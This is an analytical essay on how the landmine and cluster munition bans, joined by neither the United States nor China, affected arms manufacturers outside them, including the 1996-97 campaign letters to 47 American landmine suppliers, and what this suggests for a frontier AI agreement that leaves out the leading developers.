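# How weapons bans without the major powers changed the arms industry, and what that implies for frontier AI

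## The two treaties, the states outside them and the companies that made the weapons

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans landmines that target people, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. Most of the world's states have joined them, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea have joined neither. Several companies in those countries stopped making the weapons anyway, though the treaties did not legally require them to. Stigma, investors and shrinking demand may explain why, as may causes unrelated to the treaties.

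The same puzzle now comes up in discussions of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and governments that want limits may have to begin without the United States or China. The weapons treaties are an obvious precedent for such a partial-membership agreement, one that does not include the leading producers of what it restricts. How good a precedent they are depends on what happened to the arms makers and why.

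In treaty law, a state party has ratified or acceded to a treaty and is bound by it. A signatory has signed but not ratified, and has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A non-party has no obligations under the treaty.

### The weapons and what they leave behind

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge, buried or laid on the ground by soldiers, that goes off when a person steps on it, pulls a tripwire or comes close. Because the victim sets it off, it works the same way on a soldier during a war and on a farmer twenty years later. Anti-vehicle mines need far more weight to detonate and fall outside the 1997 ban, although Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck* points out that they also hit civilian vehicles.

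A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired by artillery, that opens in the air and releases submunitions over a wide area. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that this spread makes it impossible to separate civilians from combatants in populated places, and that unexploded submunitions remain on the ground like landmines.

The second harm comes mostly from the number of submunitions used. The M483A1, a common American 155-millimetre artillery shell, carries 88. If 5 percent fail to explode, a hundred shells leave about 440 live explosives on the ground. American aircraft dropped roughly 270 million submunitions on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and people there are still finding unexploded ones.

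Civilians suffer most of the harm from landmines and cluster munitions. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the highest total in five years, and that about 84 percent of them were civilians. The case for banning cluster munitions was built on the harm they do in peacetime, but remnants caused only 117 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025. Attacks, nearly all of them in Ukraine, caused the rest.

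### Two negotiations without the major powers

Governments first tried to deal with mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations agreement that restricts particular weapons one by one. Its talks run by consensus, so any participant can block a result. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that by the mid-1990s the talks had produced only modest new limits on mines, because the heaviest users would not accept more.

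Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, then called a meeting in Ottawa to plan a way forward, and 50 states and 24 observers attended it in October 1996. At its close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban on antipersonnel mines. Small and middle powers that already agreed with one another did most of the work, in close partnership with the campaigners. When delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the text, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state had a veto. The United States took part and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay before the main duties applied, and a definition that would exclude the antipersonnel mines packed with its anti-tank systems. The other delegations refused, and the United States was not among the 122 states that signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. The treaty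 entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms agreement.

Norway repeated the method ten years later. After a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate a cluster munitions treaty, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 states committed there to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the text on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed away from Dublin. In 2011 the parties to the older convention considered a weaker protocol, which would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980 and left many newer ones in service, but they could not agree on that either.

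The absence of the major powers was partly the organisers' choice. Giving up consensus got them a total prohibition but lost them the states that would have insisted on exceptions for favoured users.

### What the treaties forbid

The two treaties impose nearly identical core duties. Each state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, or to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer it. It also undertakes not to help anyone else do so, and some governments read this as covering investment in companies that make the weapon. Neither treaty permits reservations, the declarations states often use to opt out of articles they object to.

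Mine Ban Treaty members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The cluster convention gives its members eight years for stocks and ten for clearance, and they can ask for extensions. Both treaties let members keep a small number of weapons for training in detection and clearance.

States have done well on the whole at destroying their stockpiles. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaigns' research arm, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that 94 states have finished the job, destroying more than 55 million mines, though Greece and Ukraine have missed their deadlines by well over a decade. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 state parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and that none has declared stocks still to be destroyed.

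The cluster convention requires state parties to urge non-parties to join and to make their best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It also allows state parties to take part in military operations alongside non-parties that might use these weapons. American allies wanted the second provision because without it a British or German officer in a joint headquarters could have faced prosecution for an American strike that used cluster munitions.

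Nobody inspects compliance with either treaty. States parties file annual reports on their stocks and clearance, but only about half of those in the cluster convention do so regularly. The campaign's own researchers do most of the outside monitoring. Their lists of producers are the standard reference, but they come from an organisation that wants the weapons eliminated.

The obligations also fall on states, and each state party must apply them to companies and individuals through its own criminal law. Thirty-three parties have passed specific laws for the cluster convention, and another 42 regard their existing laws as sufficient. Manufacturers in Rhode Island or Seoul are not subject to any such law.

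### What counts as a cluster munition

Drafters of a ban on landmines could define the weapon as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which excludes mines that a soldier fires by remote control. Cluster munitions were harder to define, because armies had been developing versions with sensors, self-destruct devices and few submunitions, and governments that owned these versions argued that they did not cause the harm a ban was meant to prevent.

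Article 2 of the convention starts broadly. A cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Containers for flares, smoke or chaff fall outside the definition, as do munitions that serve only for air defence or that produce electronic effects. Scatterable mines come under the Mine Ban Treaty instead. The article then exempts a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

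1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inert if self-destruction fails, for instance by running down its battery.

A weapon that meets four of the five criteria is still illegal for state parties. The list also contains no failure rate, a deliberate departure from the US approach. The Pentagon announced in mid-2008 that it would phase out cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded.

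The CBU-105 shows how far apart the two approaches are. This American bomb, made by the conglomerate Textron, holds ten canisters that each release four disc-shaped warheads. The warheads search for the heat and outline of a vehicle and fire at it from above. They have self-destruct and self-deactivation features, and Textron put their failure rate below 1 percent. The bomb was acceptable under the American test, but the convention bans it because it releases 40 warheads and the limit is nine. It would still exceed the limit if the canisters were counted instead, since there are ten.

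There was good reason to distrust claimed failure rates. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel used the M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct fuze and a claimed failure rate of around 1 percent. Researchers who examined the strike sites for Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation, found that about 10 percent had failed. Manufacturers measure reliability on test ranges, using new munitions on firm ground, and combat conditions differ on both counts. Some CBU-105s also failed when the Saudi-led coalition used them in Yemen in 2015. Investigators photographed canisters on the ground with the warheads still attached.

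The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are sensor-fuzed artillery shells that meet all five conditions, so state parties may make, buy and export them. Each shell carries two submunitions of more than four kilograms apiece, which scan the ground for an armoured vehicle as they descend and disable themselves if they find none. Germany, France and Sweden are all state parties, and their delegations in Dublin very likely cared where the lines fell. Still, two heavy submunitions per shell leave far fewer remnants than 88 light ones, and the exemption gave governments with a military use for the technology a reason to sign. It also lets a company give up cluster munitions, as the convention defines them, and still sell a weapon that scatters submunitions.

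### Members and producers today

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 state parties in late 2025. Five European states near Russia have since withdrawn and Lebanon has joined, leaving 162. The states that never joined include the six countries named at the outset and, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, North Korea and Cuba. The cluster convention had 112 state parties and 12 signatories in September 2026. Human Rights Watch counts both groups as members, for a total of 124, but only the state parties are fully bound.

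In December 2025, 138 states voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution backing the cluster munitions convention, including 25 that were not members of the convention. Only Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, the United States for the first time since the yearly votes began in 2015.

The campaign's researchers list 12 non-parties as producers of antipersonnel mines and 18 as producers of cluster munitions. A country stays on the list if it keeps the capacity to produce the weapons or has never promised not to, so it is more useful to separate the states with signs of recent production from the rest.

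| | Antipersonnel mines (late 2025) | Cluster munitions (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of recent production or development | India, Myanmar, Russia, South Korea | China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia, South Korea |
| On the list without such signs | Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore, Vietnam | Brazil, Egypt, Greece, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore, Türkiye, Ukraine, United States |

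Nine countries appear in both columns. The United States and Israel, both outside the mine treaty, are not in the mine column. Brazil, Greece, Romania and Türkiye belong to the mine treaty but are in the cluster munition column, so governments have evidently judged the two weapons separately. The American entry may change soon, because Handicap International reports no evidence of new cluster munition production in the United States but signs that the government plans it. The mine column will probably grow too, since it was compiled before Poland and Finland left the mine treaty, and both plan to manufacture mines.

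### Who buys and who makes

In practice, governments are the only lawful customers for either weapon, so a firm that loses its army contracts cannot turn to households or other businesses, as a maker of trucks or engines could. Orders come in large, irregular batches, and a production line may close between them simply because the armed forces have enough.

An arms maker's home government is usually its first buyer, and it also decides who else may buy, because arms exports need a licence. It can keep that control after the sale. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, which needed US approval even though the weapons were already in Türkiye. Private Turkish, American and Bulgarian firms were to handle the delivery, although Bulgaria is a state party to the convention.

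At least 15 countries have transferred more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others. The treaties closed part of this export market because member states can no longer buy, but the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and India can still order as much as they want. A producer that supplies one of them could still have work after losing every buyer in Europe.

Makers fall broadly into two groups. Some are publicly traded conglomerates, such as Textron, which also builds Bell helicopters and Cessna aircraft. Any one type of munition is a small part of such a company's sales, and the rest of its business depends on outside shareholders, banks and foreign customers. Others, such as China's Norinco and Pakistan Ordnance Factories, are state-owned. They have no outside shareholders to lose, and the ministry that orders the weapon may also appoint the management. Singapore's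 ST Engineering falls between the two groups because its shares trade publicly but its largest shareholder is the state investment company Temasek. Investors can put pressure on a company like Textron directly, but to stop production at a state-owned factory, campaigners have to persuade the government.

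## How to tell an effect of the treaties from other causes

Textron no longer makes cluster bombs, and campaigners credit the stigma that the convention helped to spread. They may be right, but judging the claim requires knowing what kind of change is at issue and what the company would have done without the convention.

### Four meanings of change

People who say that the arms industry changed its behaviour may mean any of four outcomes. They form a ladder, from the easiest to reach to the hardest:

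1. A government or company pledges not to make the weapon.
2. A company exits, which means that it publicly and actually stops making the weapon or its key components.
3. Production ends in a whole country, in private and state-owned factories alike.
4. World supply falls, because all the producers together make less.

Each outcome needs its own evidence, because one does not guarantee the next. A pledge, for example, may not last. President Obama announced in 2014 that the United States would use antipersonnel mines only on the Korean peninsula and would stop developing types that violated the Mine Ban Treaty. The Trump administration loosened those limits in 2020, the Biden administration tightened them again in 2022, and the second Trump administration scrapped them in December 2025. *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), from the American research organisation CNA, describes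 the country as continuing to "waver awkwardly". By contrast, a treaty member that wants to leave has to give six months' notice, and a member at war cannot leave until the war ends.

A company's exit also doesn't necessarily leave its country's army without the weapon. After Textron's last deliveries in 2017, campaigners knew of no American company still making cluster munitions. In September 2025, according to Handicap International, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them and ship them to the United States.

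UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped producing cluster munitions (a different 18 from those still listed as producers). All except Argentina had joined the convention. So the evidence of change outside the convention is almost entirely pledges and exits.

World supply is harder still to judge, because factories in one country can expand when those in another close. A June 2026 paper for the review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions noted that production by non-parties had increased since the previous review in 2020–21. There is no public count of how many cluster munitions the world makes in a year, so we can't tell whether the increase exceeds what the former producers gave up. Figures for destroyed stockpiles don't help, because a country can destroy old munitions while its companies make new ones. The United States destroyed about 3.7 million cluster munitions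 between 2008 and 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*, and Textron was making new ones for most of that time.

### The treaty, the campaign and the norm

A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose an air force buys 500 cluster bombs annually before a treaty and none ten years after it. If the air force had already planned, for reasons unrelated to the treaty, to cut its annual purchases to 50, the treaty accounts for at most 50 of the 500 lost orders.

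Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so researchers estimate it from comparisons, and the estimates depend heavily on the method. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether governments complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. Correcting for this selection, along with other changes to the model, cut the estimate to 13 points.

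Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the difference came from the other changes. Correcting for selection alone lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. Matching signatories with similar governments that had not signed gave a result close to the original. They also argued that the governments that sign are mostly those that intend to comply, but that signing still gives them more to lose by breaking their word when it becomes tempting.

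That method compares members with non-members, but the question here is how the treaties affected non-members. The American government and American companies heard the same campaign as everyone else, so their behavior cannot show what would have happened without the treaty. Comparisons between companies are more promising, because some depended much more than others on foreign investors and customers.

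It also matters whether the influence being tested is the treaty as law, the campaign against the weapon or the norm against using it, because discussions of "the treaty" often combine all three. The law affects a company in a non-member country only indirectly, when member countries stop buying from it or forbid their banks to finance it. The campaign consists of organisations that can put pressure on a company in any country, with or without a treaty. The norm is the wider expectation that respectable governments do not use the weapon, and stigma is the disapproval that comes from defying it.

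Dates can sometimes separate a treaty's effects from other causes. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty existed. The treaty's legal force cannot have caused that decision, but the campaign for a ban or an emerging norm could have. This matters to governments considering a new agreement, because a popular movement is harder for them to create than a treaty.

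Still, the three reinforce one another. The cluster munitions convention gave campaigners a legal definition that covered Textron's bomb, so they did not have to argue with the company about the bomb's reliability.

### Other reasons to stop

Falling orders are the simplest alternative explanation, since a manufacturer whose customers have enough weapons will close its production line whether or not anyone has criticised it.

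A military may also have its own plans to replace a weapon. According to Just Security's *Undermining Norms?*, the United States has spent over $2 billion since the late 1990s on technologies that could replace antipersonnel mines. Its remaining mines expire when their batteries run out. A company that makes these mines loses its market even if the Mine Ban Treaty has no effect on its investors.

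The home government's export decisions can end a product too. In May 2016 the US government suspended deliveries of Textron's bomb to Saudi Arabia because of its use in or near civilian areas of Yemen, and Textron announced its exit in August. Finally, mergers and restructurings bring in managers who may drop a small inherited contract because it does not fit the rest of the business. Northrop Grumman acquired its cluster munitions work by buying another company, and later gave that work up.

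Some of these causes may themselves be results of the norm. The political scientists Naomi Egel and Adam Bower, who wrote the Just Security article, treat the $2 billion as evidence that the United States was adapting to the ban. If so, the norm worked by prompting replacement, and replacement is not a competing explanation. But armies also replace weapons that endanger or slow down their own troops, so judging the norm's effect also requires knowing why the government decided as it did.

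### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can be put to every company or country that stopped:

1. Did the change follow the treaty? A company that left the business long before anyone proposed a ban did not leave because of it. The signing date is too late a starting point, however. Simmons and Hopkins point out that governments may start complying before they formally commit themselves, and companies can anticipate a ban as well. The reasonable starting points are October 1996 for mines and February 2007 for cluster munitions, when governments publicly set out to conclude the two treaties.
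2. Did the company have orders to lose? If it had none, the exit was nearly free, and stigma may explain the announcement better than the decision. A company that turned down paying work is much stronger evidence.
3. What reason did the company give, and to whom? A letter to a campaign group, a notice to a bank and a remark on a call with investors have different audiences. A reason is more believable when the company gives it to people who would rather not hear it.
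4. Did similar companies without the pressure behave differently? The ideal comparison is between two makers that faced the same fall in orders, only one of which depended on foreign shareholders.
5. Did anyone else take over the line? Another company may buy the machinery, or another country may fill the orders.

The first four questions are about why a company left a business, and the last is about how much its exit changed supply. Pressure can cause an exit that has little effect on supply, because a competitor takes over the business.

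### Who keeps the record

Most of what the public knows about producers comes from organisations that campaign against them. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 and contributes to its annual report. The coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) says the coalition works "to change the policy and practice of governments and organizations". The groups that press a company to stop production are therefore often the ones that report that it has stopped and explain why.

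The bias is mostly in how sources explain why companies left. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* announced Textron's exit on behalf of a campaign that had spent years trying to bring it about. The coalition's acting director said the decision should "definitely" be seen in the light of growing stigma. Textron had cited a decline in orders and "the current political climate", which could mean stigma, the Saudi suspension or both. Human Rights Watch later presented Northrop Grumman's withdrawal as a sign of spreading stigma but traced Textron's exit to the end of the Saudi sales.

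Campaigners are more careful about saying that production has ended. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which compiled the campaign's list of producers, kept Textron on the list in 2017 because the company was still delivering bombs, even though it had announced its exit. This caution also suits the campaign, since the list is one of its main means of pressure, but it makes a false report of an exit less likely.

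Counts of producers also need careful reading. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists nine recent producers. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), another member of the coalition, omits two of them, Myanmar and Poland, although both sources draw on the same report. The lists probably differ because they cover different dates.

Company statements can understate the role of stigma. A listed company can be sued for misleading investors, so its lawyers prefer reasons it can document, such as a fall in orders. Admitting to moral pressure would also imply that the product had always been wrong, which is awkward when the customer is the company's own government. A filing that doesn't mention stigma is therefore weak evidence that stigma played no part. Statements of fact, such as when Textron's chief executive told investors in July 2017 that the company had completed its final delivery, are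 more reliable because errors in them are easier to expose.

State-owned makers seldom have to explain their decisions to anyone outside government, and information about their governments' arsenals is also scarce. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019), nearly all of the 33 states then outside the Mine Ban Treaty probably held mines, but few details were available. Exits by listed companies are visible, but a state factory may stop or restart production without any announcement. A list of known exits therefore overstates how much private ownership matters, by an amount that no one can estimate.

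### Whether treaties without the great powers change outsiders

Scholars who study the effect of these treaties on non-parties have argued mostly about mines, and above all about the United States.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Richard Price (1998) gave campaigners the main credit for the mine ban, arguing that they had taught governments to see their own security interests differently. Security is a hard case for this claim, because it is where one would most expect governments to make up their own minds. Campaigners attached the ban to rules that armies already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also made officials defend mines in public, which shifted the burden of proof onto those officials. Price was writing before the treaty entered into force, so the argument explains how the ban came about better than how it later affected states outside it.

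Adam Bower defended the organisers' strategy in his 2012 dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*. He argued that a strict treaty with incomplete membership can do more to establish a norm than a weak one that the great powers endorse, because members come to expect certain conduct of one another and outsiders are then held to the same expectations. In *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020), he traced this process through 25 years of American policy. Successive administrations tried to soften criticism by conceding that mines did unacceptable harm, while still rejecting the treaty. Each concession gave critics something to hold them to. It also led to a search for alternatives and gradual changes in doctrine and purchasing, until the military had in effect abandoned the weapon.

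Bower's 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, compared the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which also began without the strongest states. According to E-International Relations' review, Bower found that several non-parties had come to support an eventual ban on mines, though others sought narrower legal rules that would let them keep some. The court had less influence, which Bower thought was partly because it intruded much further on state sovereignty and relied more on powerful states' resources. The mine ban is therefore a favourable case, and an agreement that demanded more of the great powers might not do as well.

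*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. The record on cluster munitions fits this argument well. No state party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions is confirmed to have used them since 2008, and all ten countries that used them in the convention's first 15 years were outside it. This could mean that the convention restrains its members, or that governments expecting to need the weapon stayed out. Non-parties, too, may give up a weapon because they no longer need it and then take credit for restraint.

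Steven Groves and Ted Bromund of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected on different grounds. In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (2010), they argued that a ban would seriously weaken the defence of the United States and its allies, especially in Korea. This conflicts with the claim that the United States lost nothing by holding back. If the mines were so valuable, there must be some reason why American forces have not used them since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one minor incident in Afghanistan in 2002. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) also rejects the view that only militarily useless weapons get banned, and holds that the two treaties restrained American policy. But American forces spent much of that period patrolling among civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, where mines would have been of little use.

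Writing in 2021, after Trump had relaxed the rules, Egel and Bower found that practice had hardly changed, with no sign of new use or purchases. The Pentagon had finished its review in 2018 but did not announce the result until 2020, and they took the delay as reluctance to defy international opinion.

Later events have gone against them. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, after the US had refused for three decades to transfer them. In a memo of 2 December 2025, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth lifted all geographic limits on mines and halted the destruction of usable stocks (US Department of War, 2025). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Lithuania, like Finland and Poland, is leaving the treaty and plans to make mines.

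Some restraint survives in the memo. Hegseth kept the ban on mines that stay active indefinitely, required the rest to self-destruct within 30 days, and reserved them for "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". But he invoked the weaker protocol on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the legal standard, and the memo contains no reference to the Mine Ban Treaty. On this evidence, the sceptics are more convincing about how long restraint lasts once a military wants the weapon back. Bower's account is more convincing about why the United States spent so much on alternatives in the meantime, which the sceptics have not explained.

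## Stigma and the American landmine makers

No treaty required American companies to stop making landmines. Campaigners and many scholars credit stigma with persuading some to stop. Stigma is shared condemnation that makes association with a product damaging even where the product is legal. The best test of its effect on companies came in 1996 and 1997, when Human Rights Watch asked 47 American firms to give up any future part in making antipersonnel mines.

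### How stigma works on a company

Stigma attaches to the product itself, so it falls on careful manufacturers as well as careless ones. Other pressures can look like stigma. Legal risk comes from courts and regulators and disappears if the law permits the product. Sales fall when buyers have enough of a product or find something better, whatever they think of it morally. Bad publicity usually follows something a particular company did, such as selling a faulty batch, and the company can recover by fixing the fault. The clearest sign of stigma is a company dropping a legal and profitable line because it doesn't want its name on it.

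Campaigners against weapons deliberately stigmatise them. The political science blog Duck of Minerva calls the method "a form of persuasive humiliation". It quotes the British group Landmine Action, which argued that stigmatising a weapon had effects far beyond the states that signed an agreement.

Campaigners first show publicly that a company makes the product or some part of it. They then connect that part to the people it has injured, because most people see nothing wrong with a capacitor until they learn it was used in a landmine. Employees, shareholders and customers who didn't know about the connection start to object, or managers expect that they will. Finally, the company publicly pledges to stop. The pledge makes it harder for the company to quietly accept a new mine contract later, because it would also be accused of lying.

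This only works if people find the product shameful, and armies had long treated mines as ordinary equipment. Price's explanation, that campaigners tied mines to rules armies already accepted and made officials defend the weapons in public, accounts for part of the change. Petrova adds in *Humanitarian Arms Control I* that aid organisations working in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan after the Cold War became the experts on the damage because they had first-hand information about it. They argued that the harm to civilians far outweighed any military benefit. Governments that wanted to keep mines then had to show that they were indispensable, which is much harder than showing that they were useful.

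Petrova (2010), in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, uses this history to argue against the common view that governments ban only weapons they no longer need. The two sides disputed whether mines were still effective, so we can't simply assume that mines became obsolete first and that this led to the ban. The argument is good, but it makes the question hard to settle. If campaigners can change what soldiers think of a weapon, a general's statement that mines are useless may be evidence for either view.

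### The letter to 47 companies

No American company made a mine from start to finish. According to Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997), the Pentagon usually gave a contract to one large firm, which bought parts from many others, and contractors often did the final assembly in government-owned factories. Most of the 47 companies were therefore suppliers, and some of their parts could also have been used in pagers or refrigerators.

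This made the companies hard to find, and the Pentagon had acknowledged fewer than half of them. The researchers' best source was the public file of a lawsuit against Accudyne, a Wisconsin company that built mines. The file contained invoices from Accudyne's suppliers, including one for 6,005 resistor networks that Allen-Bradley delivered in April 1990. The researchers also used a commercial database of defence contracts and Freedom of Information Act requests.

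Stephen Goose, who directed the organisation's arms research and chaired the steering committee of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, then wrote to each company. In the letter, which Human Rights Watch later published, he told the company that it was on a list of manufacturers and that the campaign would publicise the list and call on shareholders and other citizens to act. He asked the company to decide, before publication, to take no part in producing antipersonnel mines, and said the campaign would announce the decisions of companies that agreed at the same time. He also listed governments that had recently prohibited production and offered Motorola's new policy as a model.

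Motorola had acted first because of a discovery in 1995, when a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla unscrewing the cap of a Chinese Type 72 mine that had a Motorola chip inside. The company began investigating its exports and opened talks with Human Rights Watch and a veterans' organisation. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its parts were also in two American mine systems, Volcano and Gator, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine, and it sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy.

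By April 1997, 17 companies had renounced future involvement in landmine production. They were Motorola, the defence firms Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance, the explosives maker Dyno Nobel, ten smaller electronics firms (ASC Capacitors, AVX, Compensated Devices, Kalmus, Kemet, Microsemi, S&K, Siliconix, S W Electronics and TLSI), Mathews Associates, MascoTech and Plastic Products. Many of the others copied Motorola's wording almost exactly. Human Rights Watch thought the smaller companies in particular saw Motorola as a leader on a moral issue.

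Another 17 companies refused in writing, and 13 sent no written reply.

### Why the others refused

Companies most often objected that they were not "mine producers", which was true in the sense that none of them made a whole mine. Vishay, which made electronic components, said it often didn't know who used its parts or for what, and hinted that it might sue if Human Rights Watch named it. Other companies that raised the same problem eventually signed the pledge, because it covered only parts that a company *knowingly* sold for mines.

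Alliant Techsystems had the most at stake. It and its subsidiary Accudyne won roughly $486 million in contracts for antipersonnel and anti-tank mines between 1985 and 1995. Its chief executive, Richard Schwartz, praised the campaign for drawing attention to a terrible problem but said it was irresponsible to suggest that Alliant had contributed to it. He was trying to keep Alliant's mines, which were supposedly safer because they destroyed themselves after a set time, from being condemned with the rest. He thought the campaign should have stigmatised governments that broke international law.

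Raytheon replied that it was no longer in the landmine business and understood the "flexibility" of Motorola's statement, but that it did not generally renounce lines of business. Quantic Industries, which made components used in several mines, called the matter a political decision and wished the campaign luck with public officials. AAI, a Maryland defence contractor, first wrote that it did not make landmine systems and did not intend to. When Human Rights Watch congratulated it, AAI asked to be left off the list of companies that had renounced mines. Its plans had apparently not changed, so it must have objected to the public declaration, perhaps because the Pentagon was its customer.

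General Electric was the best-known name on the list. Its direct mine contracts with the Pentagon were worth only $667,000 between 1989 and 1992, but the Italian manufacturer Tecnovar told Human Rights Watch that GE subsidiaries had supplied enough plastic and rubber between 1979 and 1993 for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines and 1.2 million anti-tank mines. GE replied that it knew of no active contracts or current direct sales to mine makers. It would not discuss the past or promise anything about the future, and one representative worried that GE would be held responsible for "historical" events. Human Rights Watch concluded that the company wanted to avoid embarrassment, which is probably right. This suggests that stigma can discourage a pledge as well as encourage one, because renouncing mines would have drawn attention to an involvement that few of GE's customers knew about.

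### What the pledges are worth as evidence

The companies made their pledges too early for the Mine Ban Treaty's legal force to have caused them. The letters that Human Rights Watch cites show that at least seven of the 17 companies, including Motorola, had renounced mines by the end of September 1996, before Canada invited governments to conclude a treaty. All 17 had done so before delegates negotiated the text in Oslo, and states did not sign it until December 1997. The campaign could have caused the pledges, and so could national bans, which the letter mentioned. Companies may also have anticipated an international agreement, since President Clinton had called for one in May 1996.

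The companies also gave up almost no business by renouncing mines. The Pentagon had ordered new mines to replace those it used in the 1991 Gulf War, and manufacturers finished the last of those contracts in late 1996. Human Rights Watch believed that no American factory had made an antipersonnel mine since that November. Stocks stood at 14 million, and the Pentagon had told Congress in October 1994 that it planned no purchases through fiscal year 2004. *Fields of Nightmares* (Hogendoorn 1998), an article by a Human Rights Watch researcher, says that production had stopped because the stockpiles were full. Several companies said in their letters of renunciation that they had no current orders. Plastic Products came closest to giving up real work when it told Accudyne that it would stop moulding mine parts and return the tooling.

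The companies gave mostly moral reasons, but they gave them to a campaign organisation that wanted to hear them and was about to publish its list. Motorola's manual is better evidence of sincerity, since its readers were the company's own employees. So is the reply from Compensated Devices, whose president agreed to the request even though he thought the campaign should concentrate on long-lived mines and leave self-destructing ones for later.

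Past earnings from mines don't explain which companies refused to renounce the business. Olin and Dyno Nobel renounced it even though factories they owned had won landmine contracts worth $86 million and $46 million, while GE refused. Exposure to shareholders wasn't enough to make a company renounce mines either. Kemet, which was publicly listed, and Hughes, which belonged to General Motors, both did, but at least 11 of the 30 holdouts were also listed or were subsidiaries of listed companies.

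Foreign-owned companies were more likely to renounce mines. Going by the owners that Human Rights Watch recorded, five of the six foreign-owned companies did so, compared with 12 of the 41 American-owned ones. The five had parent companies in Germany, Japan and Norway. Foreign ownership may not be the reason, since six companies are too few to prove much and at least three of the five were electronics firms, which may have been readier to renounce mines anyway.

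In August 1996, Dyno Nobel told Human Rights Watch that "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances might lead it to supply mine components again. The Norwegian government owned a majority of the parent company and had banned production at home. Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary evade the ban, and within days Dyno Nobel ruled out any future production. Norway had thus influenced a factory in a country that did not support a ban. This is the best evidence in the campaign for this kind of influence, although the pressure came through a state shareholder, and few arms companies have one abroad.

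No competitor took over from the 17 companies that renounced landmine work, because there was none to take over. Human Rights Watch evidently saw that competitors could step in, since it urged them not to fill any gap in the market for components. If production had resumed, a prime contractor could probably have replaced most of the 17 easily, because many of their parts were standard and 30 other suppliers had not renounced the work.

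The campaign also achieved less after publication than before it. It had planned to focus fully on the 30 holdouts, and conditions between April 1997 and early 2000 were favourable. More than 120 states signed the treaty, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty entered into force. Two more companies renounced mines by March 1998, bringing the total to 19. In April 2000 Human Rights Watch wrote to 27 of the remaining holdouts. Its *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that only Quantic had changed its position. Three companies seemed to have gone out of business, and the other 23, including GE, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant, had still not renounced mines.

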